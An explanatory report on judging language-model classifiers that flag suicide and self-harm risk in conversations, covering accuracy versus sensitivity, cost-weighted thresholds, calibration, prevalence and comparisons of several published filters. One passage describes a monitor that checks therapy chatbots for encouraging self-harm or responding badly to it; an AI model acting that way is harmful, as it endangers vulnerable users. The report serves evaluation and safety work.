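# Missed Warnings and False Alarms: Judging Language-Model Classifiers That Flag Risk in Conversations

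## How a risk classifier can be accurate and still miss the people who need help

A risk classifier is a program that checks a message or a whole conversation for signs of danger, such as suicide or self-harm, that call for more than an ordinary reply. Chatbot companies, telehealth services and schools use them because people disclose such dangers in writing at all hours, and in more messages than any staff could read. Many newer classifiers are language models, the kind of system that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

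Escalation means any step beyond the normal reply, such as showing a crisis line, alerting a human reviewer, or contacting family or emergency services. Some of these steps are much more intrusive than others. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, runs a small model over active conversations, and when the model detects possible suicidal thoughts, the user sees a banner with a helpline and other sources of human support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer process for adults who have named a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring flags a conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message without the transcript.

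In the textbook design, the classifier first estimates the risk from the text, say a 3% probability that this person needs escalation. It then compares the estimate with a threshold someone chose beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the classifier flags the conversation, which triggers the escalation. Otherwise the conversation continues as usual.

### Four outcomes, and the measures built from them

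Every such decision has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a flagged message that needed escalation, and a true negative (TN) is an unflagged message that did not need it. A false negative (FN), or miss, is an unflagged message that needed escalation. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a flagged message that did not need it.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 need escalation. This share, called the prevalence, is 1%. System A misses 60 of the 100 and raises 20 false alarms. System B misses 5 and raises 300. A third system never flags anything.

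| Measure | Formula | System A | System B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all decisions | 99.2% | 96.95% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 40% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.8% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% | 24.1% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |

A has the highest accuracy and B the lowest, two points below a system that does nothing. Since 99 of every 100 messages need no escalation, accuracy mostly measures how a classifier handles those 99, and missing 60 people lowers A's accuracy by only 0.6 of a percentage point. B would still rank last if engineers cut its false alarms from 300 to 100 while it still missed only 5 people, because it would make 105 errors and the system that does nothing makes 100.

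Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low-risk. Classifiers that do this also arise in practice. Elkan (2001) noted in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when one class is rare, a standard method for building decision trees often prunes the tree to a single node, which labels every case as the common class.

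Accuracy can also fail to distinguish between systems. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested several versions of one screening pipeline on Reddit posts, and their accuracy ranged only from 0.790 to 0.799. Every version missed the same five posts from SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts. Those were 10% of the posts sampled from that forum, and the study used this miss rate as its primary clinical measure. The pipeline also raised false alarms on about 23% of the posts from forums counted as safe. Those forums included ones for depression and anxiety, where people also write distressing things, and the study attributes the high rate to the labels. All the measures in the table share this weakness because they depend on reference answers, which can be wrong.

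Engineers who distrust accuracy often use F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 correctly gives the idle system a zero, but it still ranks A above B because a miss and a false alarm each enter the denominator once and so count the same. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one to fail both of their tests. A measure passes the first test if a model with the true probabilities always gets the best expected score. It passes the second if it either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

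Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, reverses the order and puts B ahead, 0.96 to 0.70. It also weights misses against false alarms, though less visibly. With 100 messages that show risk and 9,900 that don't, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 false alarms do, a ratio few services would choose if asked directly.

### Pricing a miss and deriving the threshold

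An evaluator can instead decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and count each miss as that many false alarms. At 20 to 1, System A totals 60 × 20 + 20 = 1,220 and System B totals 5 × 20 + 300 = 400, where lower is better. Never flagging totals 2,000 and flagging everything totals 9,900. At 1 to 1, the ranking matches the one by accuracy, with A at 80, never flagging at 100 and B at 305. B has 55 fewer misses than A but 280 more false alarms, so an evaluator should choose B if they would accept more than about 5.1 false alarms (280 / 55) to avoid a miss, and A if they would accept fewer.

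The harm from an error can be measured in units other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe a crisis-message detector they built for the telehealth company Cerebral in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. After surveying clinicians and other staff, they gave delayed help for a patient in distress 20 times the weight of extra work for human reviewers.

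A cost ratio also fixes where the threshold should sit. Take a single message with probability p of needing escalation. Write C_fn for the cost of a miss and C_fp for the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing for now. A flag is a mistake only if the message did not need escalation, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_fp. Leaving the message alone is a mistake only if it did, so the expected cost of not flagging is p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

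(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 5 to 1 it is about 17%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and the best policy is the one with the fewest errors, which is also the most accurate. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and therefore use a threshold of 50%, whether or not anyone chose it. A classifier built that way does not flag a message with a 40% chance of coming from someone at risk.

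Even correct decisions usually involve some harm. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use the example of a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. They set the harm of a missed cancer at 95, because 95% of such patients die or suffer severe illness. They set the harm of a needless operation at 5. A cancer caught in time still has a harm of 15, since some of those patients die or fall seriously ill anyway. The benefit of catching a case is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold becomes 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

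This refinement matters more for crisis messages than its effect in the cancer example suggests. The harm of a miss is the loss of whatever benefit escalation would have brought. If a banner does little to help a person in danger, failing to show it does little harm, and the case for a very low threshold is weaker. The harm of a false alarm also depends on the type of escalation. Wynants and colleagues observe that invasive surgery normally calls for a higher threshold than sending a patient for a scan. By the same reasoning, a service could reasonably show a helpline when the estimated risk reaches 2% and contact a relative only when it reaches 30%.

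Many developers set thresholds without weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors at Microsoft for risky replies by chatbots, not risky messages from users. For detectors that worked alone, they chose thresholds that maximised F1. For the first stage of a two-stage system, which passes suspicious replies to a language model to check, they chose the highest threshold that still caught at least 90% of cases. Van Calster and colleagues find no basis in decision theory for a sensitivity target of that kind. Depending on prevalence and specificity, "at least 90%" can imply very different thresholds, and so very different judgments about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

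### Why the probabilities have to be right

The threshold rule works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often messages need escalation. For example, about five in a hundred of the messages it scores at 5% should need escalation. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher scores to cases that need escalation than to cases that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case that needed escalation scores above a randomly chosen one that did not.

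A model can rank people well by risk and still give them badly wrong probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk, validated on two million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the same 20% risk threshold, the first model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second selected 206, because the second overestimated risk.

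Crisis classifiers are especially prone to this problem because developers usually train them on collections in which crises are far more common than in live traffic. Suppose half the training messages are crises, but only 1% of live messages are. If nothing else about the messages changes, a score of 50% now corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. To flag messages at a true probability of 4.8%, the developer would have to set the raw score threshold at about 83%. A raw threshold of 4.8% would flag messages with a true risk as low as about one in 2,000. Elkan gives the general formula for this correction. At Cerebral, 32% of the labelled messages were crises, compared with 0.55% of the messages patients sent during a month of live use. Swaminathan and colleagues expected this mismatch to inflate the scores and cause more false alarms rather than more misses, which they accepted because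 of how heavily they had weighted misses.

A classifier can also underestimate risk in some cases and overestimate it in others. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of veterans' cases in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini, all since superseded, rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did and the least acute cases higher.

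Some language-model classifiers receive a description of the risk and answer only yes or no, so they give no probability to check. Akpinar and colleagues report no calibration for their LLM judges (language models used to label text) for this reason. The wording of a judge's instructions still sets the balance between misses and false alarms, but readers can't tell from that wording how much weight a miss carries relative to a false alarm.

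### Moving the threshold and telling cases apart

Anyone can raise a classifier's sensitivity by lowering its threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the ovarian cancer model had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 90%. At 6%, the same model had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61% on the same patients. The threshold with the fewest errors, 31%, gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. Wynants and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as "the" sensitivity of a risk model, and they recommend that researchers report results at several thresholds.

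Systems A and B could therefore be one classifier at two settings, so a buyer can't learn much from B's 95% sensitivity about whether it is better engineered. A classifier discriminates better if it produces fewer false alarms at the same number of misses, or fewer misses at the same number of false alarms. The improved B, with 5 misses and 100 false alarms, is better than the original no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The relative harm of the two errors matters when one kind falls and the other rises.

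Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, a measure that combines both considerations. It divides the number of false alarms by the number judged as bad as one missed case, then subtracts the result from the number of true positives. If 20 false alarms are as bad as one missed case, System A scores 40 − 20/20 = 39 per 10,000 messages and System B scores 95 − 300/20 = 80. A perfect system would score 100, and one that never flags would score zero. A plot of net benefit over a range of thresholds lets readers who prefer a different ratio look up the scores for it.

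### How rarity dilutes a flag

Sensitivity and specificity each describe only one group, the people who need escalation or the people who do not. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, mixes the two groups, so it depends on their sizes:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The prevalences below come from real services, except for the 1%, which is invented. The last column applies System B's sensitivity and specificity to each prevalence, on the generous assumption that both stay the same across settings.

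| Setting | Prevalence | Share of B's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral's labelled messages | 32% | 94% |
| The invented example | 1% | 24% |
| Cerebral's live messages | 0.55% | 15% |
| ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.15% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The ChatGPT figures are estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The user figure counts explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and the message figure also counts implicit signs. The invented 1% is realistic for a service that people use for their mental health. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a therapy chatbot, clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations, although with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2%.

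A classifier can look precise on a test set where crises are common, even if most of its flags in real conversations will be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company writes that to catch a useful share of cases, "we have to tolerate some false positives."

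How many false alarms a system should tolerate again depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among a million weekly users at a prevalence of 0.15%, 1,500 would need escalation. System B would catch 1,425 of them and raise about 30,300 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, System B's errors are equivalent to about 31,800 false alarms, compared with 30,000 for never flagging anyone. System B is therefore slightly worse than doing nothing here, although with the same weighting and the same error rates its total was one-fifth of that for doing nothing at a prevalence of 1%. Fixing this would take either a higher threshold, which would miss more people who need help, or a better classifier.

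### The claim that misses deserve more weight

Most people who build or study these systems think a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a needless alert causes worry and takes up time, while a missed one may leave a person alone in the hours before a suicide attempt. Van Calster and colleagues treat this view as typical of medicine in general. Some companies openly act on it. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta says it will "err on the side of caution" and alert the parent when a teenager's intent in a conversation with its chatbot is ambiguous, knowing that some alerts will prove needless. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's 2025 data. A classifier that missed 5% of a million people would miss 50,000.

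The main reply is that false alarms also harm people and are far more common than misses. A false alarm can expose a private conversation to a parent or a stranger, and in schools it can send officials to a pupil who made a joke. It also takes up reviewers' time that someone else needs. Wynants and colleagues make this point about health systems with long waiting lists, where false positives delay treatment for patients who do need it. People who learn that candour sets off an alarm may also stop being candid, which leaves the classifier with less to detect. How heavily these harms weigh against a miss depends on what each kind of escalation does to the people who receive it, and on how often flags are wrong in live use.

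## Three safety filters tested on the same crisis messages

A company that wants to flag risky messages can use an existing safety filter instead of building its own classifier, but it needs to know how many crises the filter would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. In October 2025, researchers at Verily, a health-technology company that began inside Google, compared three filters on the same messages. Verily built one of them to detect mental health crises. The other two, OpenAI's omni-moderation, which developers can use for free, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, are general filters for harmful content.

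The main test used 1,800 simulated messages, of which two clinicians labelled 900 as crises and 900 as non-crises. The crises were of eight types: suicide, self-harm, violence towards others, abuse, neglect, psychosis, eating disorders and substance misuse. The median message length was 12 words.

| Filter | Misses (of 900) | False alarms (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
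| Verily | 9 | 7 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| OpenAI | 523 | 1 | 41.9% | 99.9% | 70.9% |
| NVIDIA | 217 | 220 | 75.9% | 75.6% | 75.7% |

Verily's filter had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than NVIDIA's, so it was better on these messages whichever error matters more. It had 514 fewer misses than OpenAI's filter and only 6 more false alarms. Choosing between the two general filters, OpenAI's and NVIDIA's, is harder. OpenAI's filter missed more than half the crises but was almost never wrong when it flagged a message. NVIDIA's filter caught three-quarters of the crises but also flagged a quarter of the other messages.

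### The same error rates at 2% prevalence

NVIDIA's filter has the higher accuracy of the two, but only because half the test messages were crises. The next table shows results for a service that receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 (2%) are crises. Verily's researchers projected the positive predictive values for that prevalence. The other figures were calculated for this report from the researchers' error counts. In the last column, each miss counts as 20 false alarms.

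| Filter | Misses (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Total cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 2 | 76 | 99.2% | 71.6% | 120 |
| OpenAI | 116 | 11 | 98.7% | 89.5% | 2,340 |
| NVIDIA | 48 | 2,396 | 75.6% | 6.0% | 3,360 |
| Never flags | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | undefined | 4,000 |

OpenAI's filter now has an accuracy of 98.7%, less than a percentage point higher than that of a system that never flags anything, and it still misses 58% of the crises. It also has the highest positive predictive value, so a reviewer who saw only its flags would find nearly all of them justified and would have no sign of the 116 people it missed. Accuracy is just as misleading for NVIDIA's filter, which catches 152 people whom a system that never flags anything would miss, yet scores 22 percentage points lower.

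NVIDIA's filter flagged those 152 people but also raised about 2,400 false alarms. It has 68 fewer misses than OpenAI's filter and about 2,385 more false alarms, or 35 for each miss it avoids. OpenAI's filter is therefore the better of the two unless an evaluator considers one miss worse than about 35 false alarms. NVIDIA's filter is better than never flagging only if the evaluator considers one miss worse than about 16 false alarms.

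The crossover between the two filters depends heavily on prevalence:

cost ratio at crossover = (difference in false-alarm rates × (1 − prevalence)) / (difference in miss rates × prevalence).

If 2% of messages are crises, NVIDIA's filter is better only if a miss is more than about 35 times as serious as a false alarm, since (0.243 × 0.98) / (0.34 × 0.02) ≈ 35. This threshold rises to 71 at 1% and to about 129 at 0.55%, the share of crises among Cerebral's live messages. At 50%, as in the test set, it is 0.7, so NVIDIA's filter is better even if a miss is slightly less serious than a false alarm.

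So an evaluator can care a lot about misses and still prefer the filter that misses more messages. A ratio of 35 to 1 may be reasonable if a flag only displays a helpline, but it is much harder to defend if staff must read every flagged message.

### What OpenAI and NVIDIA built their filters to detect

The comparison is partly unfair to the general filters. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model for identifying potentially harmful content, with categories for self-harm and violence, among others, but none for psychosis or neglect. The Verily researchers noted which crisis types overlapped with each filter's purpose. They also counted a message as caught if a general filter flagged it for any reason, so the misses below are messages that raised no flag.

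| Crisis type | Messages | Missed by OpenAI's filter | Missed by NVIDIA's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 126 | 41 | 30 |
| Self-harm | 131 | 39 | 21 |
| Violence towards others | 119 | 10 | 0 |
| Abuse | 134 | 68 | 7 |
| Substance misuse | 137 | 89 | 12 |
| Eating disorders | 125 | 91 | 52 |
| Psychosis | 130 | 103 | 41 |
| Neglect | 113 | 102 | 55 |

Some messages belonged to more than one type, so the rows add up to more than 900. About five-sixths of the messages OpenAI's filter missed fall outside suicide, self-harm and violence. The filter is the wrong tool for detecting psychosis or neglect, and its overall sensitivity of 41.9% mostly reflects that mismatch.

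The mismatch does not explain why the filter missed a third of the messages about suicide. It also does not fully explain the missed messages about eating disorders, which OpenAI names in its definitions of self-harm. The wording of those definitions may be part of the reason. They cover content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm, and statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to. Someone who writes that they no longer want to be alive has not described an act or an intention, but a clinician would want to know more.

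OpenAI's filter compares better with NVIDIA's when the comparison is limited to suicide. NVIDIA's filter missed only 11 fewer of the 126 suicide messages than OpenAI's, while its false-alarm rate on non-crises stayed at 24%. If 2% of messages were about suicide and the rest were not crises, OpenAI's filter would be the better choice unless a miss was considered more than about 137 times as bad as a false alarm.

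About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and roughly 81 only hinted at it. Even if OpenAI's filter missed every hint, it must also have missed more than 440 explicit messages. Verily's 99% sensitivity mostly reflects how well its filter detects danger that people state plainly. The filter might miss more on a service where people are guarded or joke about their distress. Of the nine crises it failed to flag in this test, five involved eating disorders, three suicide and one neglect.

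The test also presented each message alone, so it did not measure how the filters would handle a conversation. In a real conversation, what the person wrote earlier may clarify an ambiguous sentence, or a risk may emerge gradually without any single message that would raise a flag.

Verily paid for the study and employed its authors. Its filter sorts flagged messages into the same eight types that the simulated messages covered, so the test closely matched what Verily had designed the filter to do. These facts are a reason to expect Verily's lead to shrink on messages that someone else collected, but not a reason to doubt the error counts.

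The results also depend on where each filter's threshold was set. The comparison used the yes-or-no flag from OpenAI's filter, but the filter also returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to "treat moderation scores as signals for your application's policy". With only one false alarm in 900, a developer could lower the threshold considerably before false alarms became a burden. If most of the 523 missed crises scored just below the threshold, this would catch them, and the filter is much better than its sensitivity suggests. Lowering the threshold would do little if most of them scored near zero.

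### The same filters on NVIDIA's Aegis messages

The Verily researchers also ran the filters on 794 mental health messages from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset that NVIDIA created for training and testing safety filters. Clinicians labelled these messages too, and classed about half as crises.

| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, Aegis messages | False-alarm rate, Verily's messages | False-alarm rate, Aegis messages |
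|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 90.7% | 24.4% | 11.4% |

The sensitivity of OpenAI's filter more than doubled, to 0.882, and its false-alarm rate rose about ninety-fold. Lowering a filter's threshold also raises both rates, but here only the messages changed. Verily's filter still caught nearly every crisis, but its specificity fell from 0.992 to 0.859. NVIDIA's filter improved in both sensitivity and specificity.

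At 2% prevalence, the Aegis error rates would give all three filters an accuracy between 86% and 90%, well below the 98% from never flagging a message. The large differences in their weighted error totals also disappear. If one miss counts as 20 false alarms, the errors per 10,000 messages are equivalent to about 1,460 false alarms for both Verily's and OpenAI's filters and 1,490 for NVIDIA's. At the same prevalence, Verily's filter beats OpenAI's on Verily's own messages even if a miss is only 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but on the Aegis messages a miss must be about 20 times as bad.

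The origin of the Aegis messages helps explain the change. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose prompts come from several existing collections, including one of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. Annotators judged whether a prompt or the reply to it was harmful, and could mark unclear cases as needing caution. These messages resemble what content filters are designed to catch, which probably made the crises easier for OpenAI's filter to detect. NVIDIA's filter may have had a further advantage because the dataset was made to train filters of this kind, and a filter usually does better on text similar to its training data.

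The other two filters probably had higher false-alarm rates because the non-crisis messages in the Aegis test also related to mental health, and a filter that reacts to the topic would flag many of them. The false-alarm rate would probably be much lower on a general chatbot, where most messages are about subjects like homework or recipes. On a therapy chatbot, the Aegis figures may be more accurate than those from the simulated messages.

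The Verily researchers' confidence intervals describe how much a result might vary with another sample of similar messages. A service whose users write differently could see error rates far outside those intervals. At 2% prevalence, the researchers projected from the simulated messages that 89.5% of the flags from OpenAI's filter would be right (interval 71.7% to 98.9%), but from the Aegis messages they projected 15.1%. For Verily's filter, the projection fell from 71.6% (interval 57.6% to 82.2%) to 12.4%.

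### Later versions and other tests

OpenAI lists only one dated version of omni-moderation, from September 2024, and its June 2026 developer documentation still describes that version, so the 2025 results probably still apply. However, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the filter and warns that thresholds based on its scores may need recalibration.

OpenAI's own evaluation would not have revealed the missed crises. OpenAI reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.826 (1 is perfect) for detecting statements of intent to self-harm in public test data. This score summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, so a developer can't tell from it how many people the flag will miss at its default threshold.

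Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), working outside both OpenAI and Verily, ran a more direct test in *Beyond the Flag*. They tested omni-moderation on 516 posts from the SuicideWatch forum, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. They predicted the levels from the filter's scores, using cut-offs they picked by looking at the scores for these same posts. The filter reached an F1 of up to 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones.

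That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 335 of the 516 posts were high-risk and a program that called every post high-risk would score 0.79. Krishnan and colleagues also caution that it does not measure detection, since every post came from a forum about suicide. The task was to tell severe cases from milder ones.

They then tried 405 single sentences written by a clinician, which ranged from "My shoes are tied" to descriptions of an attempt in progress. The filter's F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, depending on how they combined its scores. General language models given a psychiatrist's definitions of the four levels scored between 0.84 and 0.93, so the sentences were not unusually hard.

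The filter's score fell too far to be explained by false alarms on the lower-risk sentences alone, the cause Krishnan and colleagues give. Because 135 of the 405 sentences were high-risk, a filter that called all of them high-risk would have an F1 score of 0.50, and false alarms alone can't push the score any lower. The F1 scores and the filter's accuracy across the four levels together imply that it missed at least 60 of the 135 high-risk sentences. Like the Verily study, this test found that OpenAI's filter misses many serious cases when the messages are short and written for a test.

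General safety rankings are a poor substitute for such tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, includes omni-moderation in a comparison of safety filters made in partnership with NVIDIA. The comparison uses prompts from three general collections, including WildGuardTest. Ghosh and colleagues found that suicide and self-harm were poorly represented in WildGuardMix, the larger dataset that includes WildGuardTest. A filter could therefore rank highly in the comparison and still miss most people in crisis.

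NVIDIA has since released a filter that might avoid part of the mismatch in the Verily test. According to *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b*, developers can write their own safety policy for the model to enforce. A telehealth service could define psychosis or neglect as reasons to flag a message, though it would still have to measure how well the filter followed them.

Researchers can also compare filters more fairly by setting them all to the same sensitivity and then counting false alarms. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) did this for filters that read whole conversations. Ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy model, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages, using the earlier conversation as context. Only 3.7% of the messages, about 42, signalled a risk of self-harm or of harm to others.

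The test compared MindGuard, built by the digital health company Sword Health, with general filters from Meta and OpenAI that accept custom definitions of risk. It did not include omni-moderation or NeMo Guardrails. At 95% sensitivity, the larger MindGuard model raised false alarms on 5.4% of the safe messages, compared with 8.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and 13.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. That is about 59, 96 and 145 false alarms, respectively, for about 40 risky messages caught by each model. The models' AUCs were much closer together, at 0.982, 0.970 and 0.960.

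The top-ranked filter again came from the authors' employer. The test also had few risky messages, so one more miss would lower a filter's sensitivity by over two percentage points. But the filters were compared at roughly equal sensitivity, so their ranking at that level doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

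## Three tests where a good overall score sits beside missed cases

Even a test with plenty of risk cases can give a classifier a good overall score when it misses some of them. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center built ASTRA, a monitor that reads a whole conversation between a user and a therapy chatbot and checks it for eight kinds of risky or inappropriate behaviour. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) reports a test on 100 conversations that licensed clinicians wrote for it. GPT-5 answered yes or no for each behaviour in each conversation. Two human raters supplied the reference answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

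Accuracy was at least 90% for every behaviour. The table pools the test's two rounds of 50 conversations, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Behaviour | Conversations with it | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 17 | 1 | 2 | 97% | 94% |
| User: flirting | 16 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 100% |
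| User: misuse of the chatbot | 13 | 2 | 2 | 96% | 85% |
| Chatbot: inadequate response to self-harm | 23 | 6 | 0 | 94% | 74% |
| Chatbot: inadequate response to harming others | 15 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 93% |
| Chatbot: flirting | 17 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 94% |
| Chatbot: rude or inappropriate remarks | 25 | 8 | 1 | 91% | 68% |

GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 773 of 800 answers (96.6%), but it missed 19 of the 147 behaviours that were present. Fourteen of those misses were in two categories. GPT-5 missed six of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it. Accuracy in that category was still 94%, because GPT-5 correctly judged the behaviour absent in the other 77 conversations. For rude remarks, sensitivity in the second round was only 55% (6 of 11), although accuracy was 90%. Altogether, 16 conversations had at least one miss and seven had at least one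 false alarm.

The researchers had planned to improve the prompt after the first round, but because the scores were high and they found no significant inaccuracies, they only widened one definition to cover harm to minors. GPT-5 had missed three of 12 inadequate responses to self-harm in the first round, and it missed three of 11 in the second.

Szoke also found no significant tendency towards misses over false alarms, but cautions that the test may have lacked power. For inadequate responses to self-harm, each round had three misses and no false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally likely, three errors would all be of the same kind a quarter of the time, and all six errors from both rounds would be of the same kind only about 3% of the time. This is suggestive at most, since it is one category of eight. Some errors may also be disputes about labels, since the two human raters disagreed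 on 49 of the 800 answers, while GPT-5 differed from the final reference on 27.

Szoke suggests that such monitors could err on the side of false alarms, as smoke detectors do, if the organisation has the staff to respond. ASTRA could accept some false alarms in the self-harm category, where it raised none. Szoke also suggests running the model several times and taking the majority answer. This would make the results more stable but might not reduce misses. If GPT-5 flags a conversation in two runs out of five, a majority vote leaves it unflagged.

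### What 21 out of 21 can show

GPT-5 found all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm, although the signs were only subtle in about half of them. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 84% to 100%.

If a classifier's true sensitivity is s, and its results on different conversations are independent, its chance of catching all 21 is s multiplied by itself 21 times. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit is the sensitivity at which a perfect result would happen 2.5% of the time:

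s²¹ = 0.025, so s = 0.025^(1/21) ≈ 0.84.

A classifier that misses 5% of cases would catch 21 out of 21 about a third of the time, and one that misses 10% would do so about one time in nine. The result therefore can't rule out a miss rate of 10% or even 15%. Raising the lower confidence limit on the share of cases caught to 95% would take 72 catches without a miss.

Small numbers also make it hard to compare classifiers. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. A model that read English translations found 16 of the 18 and raised six false alarms, while one that read the Arabic found 12 and raised three. Their accuracies were 87% and 85%, a difference of one call, but the Arabic model missed six high-risk calls and the English one missed two. Even this gap could be due to chance, because each high-risk call changes sensitivity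 by more than five percentage points.

### Why a trained model can ignore the rarest risks

Having few examples causes a different problem when a model has to learn from them. In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers using 1,000 conversations that GPT-4o had generated from social-media posts. Each conversation had one label for the type of concern, such as suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or an attempt, and another for severity. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 700 labelled conversations. They gave six general language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, only five examples in the prompt. All six are now old.

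The test set had 150 conversations. Its case counts below come from the published percentages, which leave two possibilities for attempts.

| Label | In all 1,000 | In the test set | Missed by BERT | Missed by RoBERTa | Missed by the general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 241 | 38 | 5 | 4 | 10 to 17 |
| Attempt | 23 | 2 or 4 | all | all | half |
| Moderate risk | 144 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 10 to 18 |
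| Severe risk | 45 | 8 | all | all | 0 to 2 |

RoBERTa classified the type of concern correctly in 77% of the conversations and BERT in 75%, compared with 31% to 45% for the general models. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the overall accuracy of the two groups as comparable. Conversations unrelated to suicide made up 57% of the dataset, and suicidal ideation made up another 24%. A model that classified only those two types correctly would be 81% accurate, so RoBERTa could reach 77% without recognising a single suicide attempt.

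The training process helps explain this failure. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and every conversation counts equally. The training set had only about 16 attempts, so they contributed little to that average. The model trained on batches of 16 conversations, and about seven in ten batches would have contained no attempts.

Conversations about attempts and about ideation can also look alike. The training set had about 169 cases of ideation and 16 of attempts, so a model that can't tell the two apart will put the chance of an attempt at about 9%. Because it chooses the more likely label, it will label every attempt as ideation. The model may have learned something about attempts, but if that only raises the probability from 9% to 30%, it will still choose ideation. Developers can sometimes recover such cases by lowering the threshold for the rare label. The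 general models had not learned these proportions, which may be why they chose the rare labels more readily.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, directly tested how the rarity of threats affects detection. They mixed 915 threatening texts with different numbers of harmless ones and fine-tuned several models on each mixture. Their published scores imply that with 10,000 harmless texts, BERT missed 81 of the 95 threats in one test set but was still 92.5% accurate overall. Llama-2, a much larger model, missed 13 after fine-tuning on the same texts. Fine-tuning can therefore work when threats are rare, at least for a larger model with more than 800 threats to learn from.

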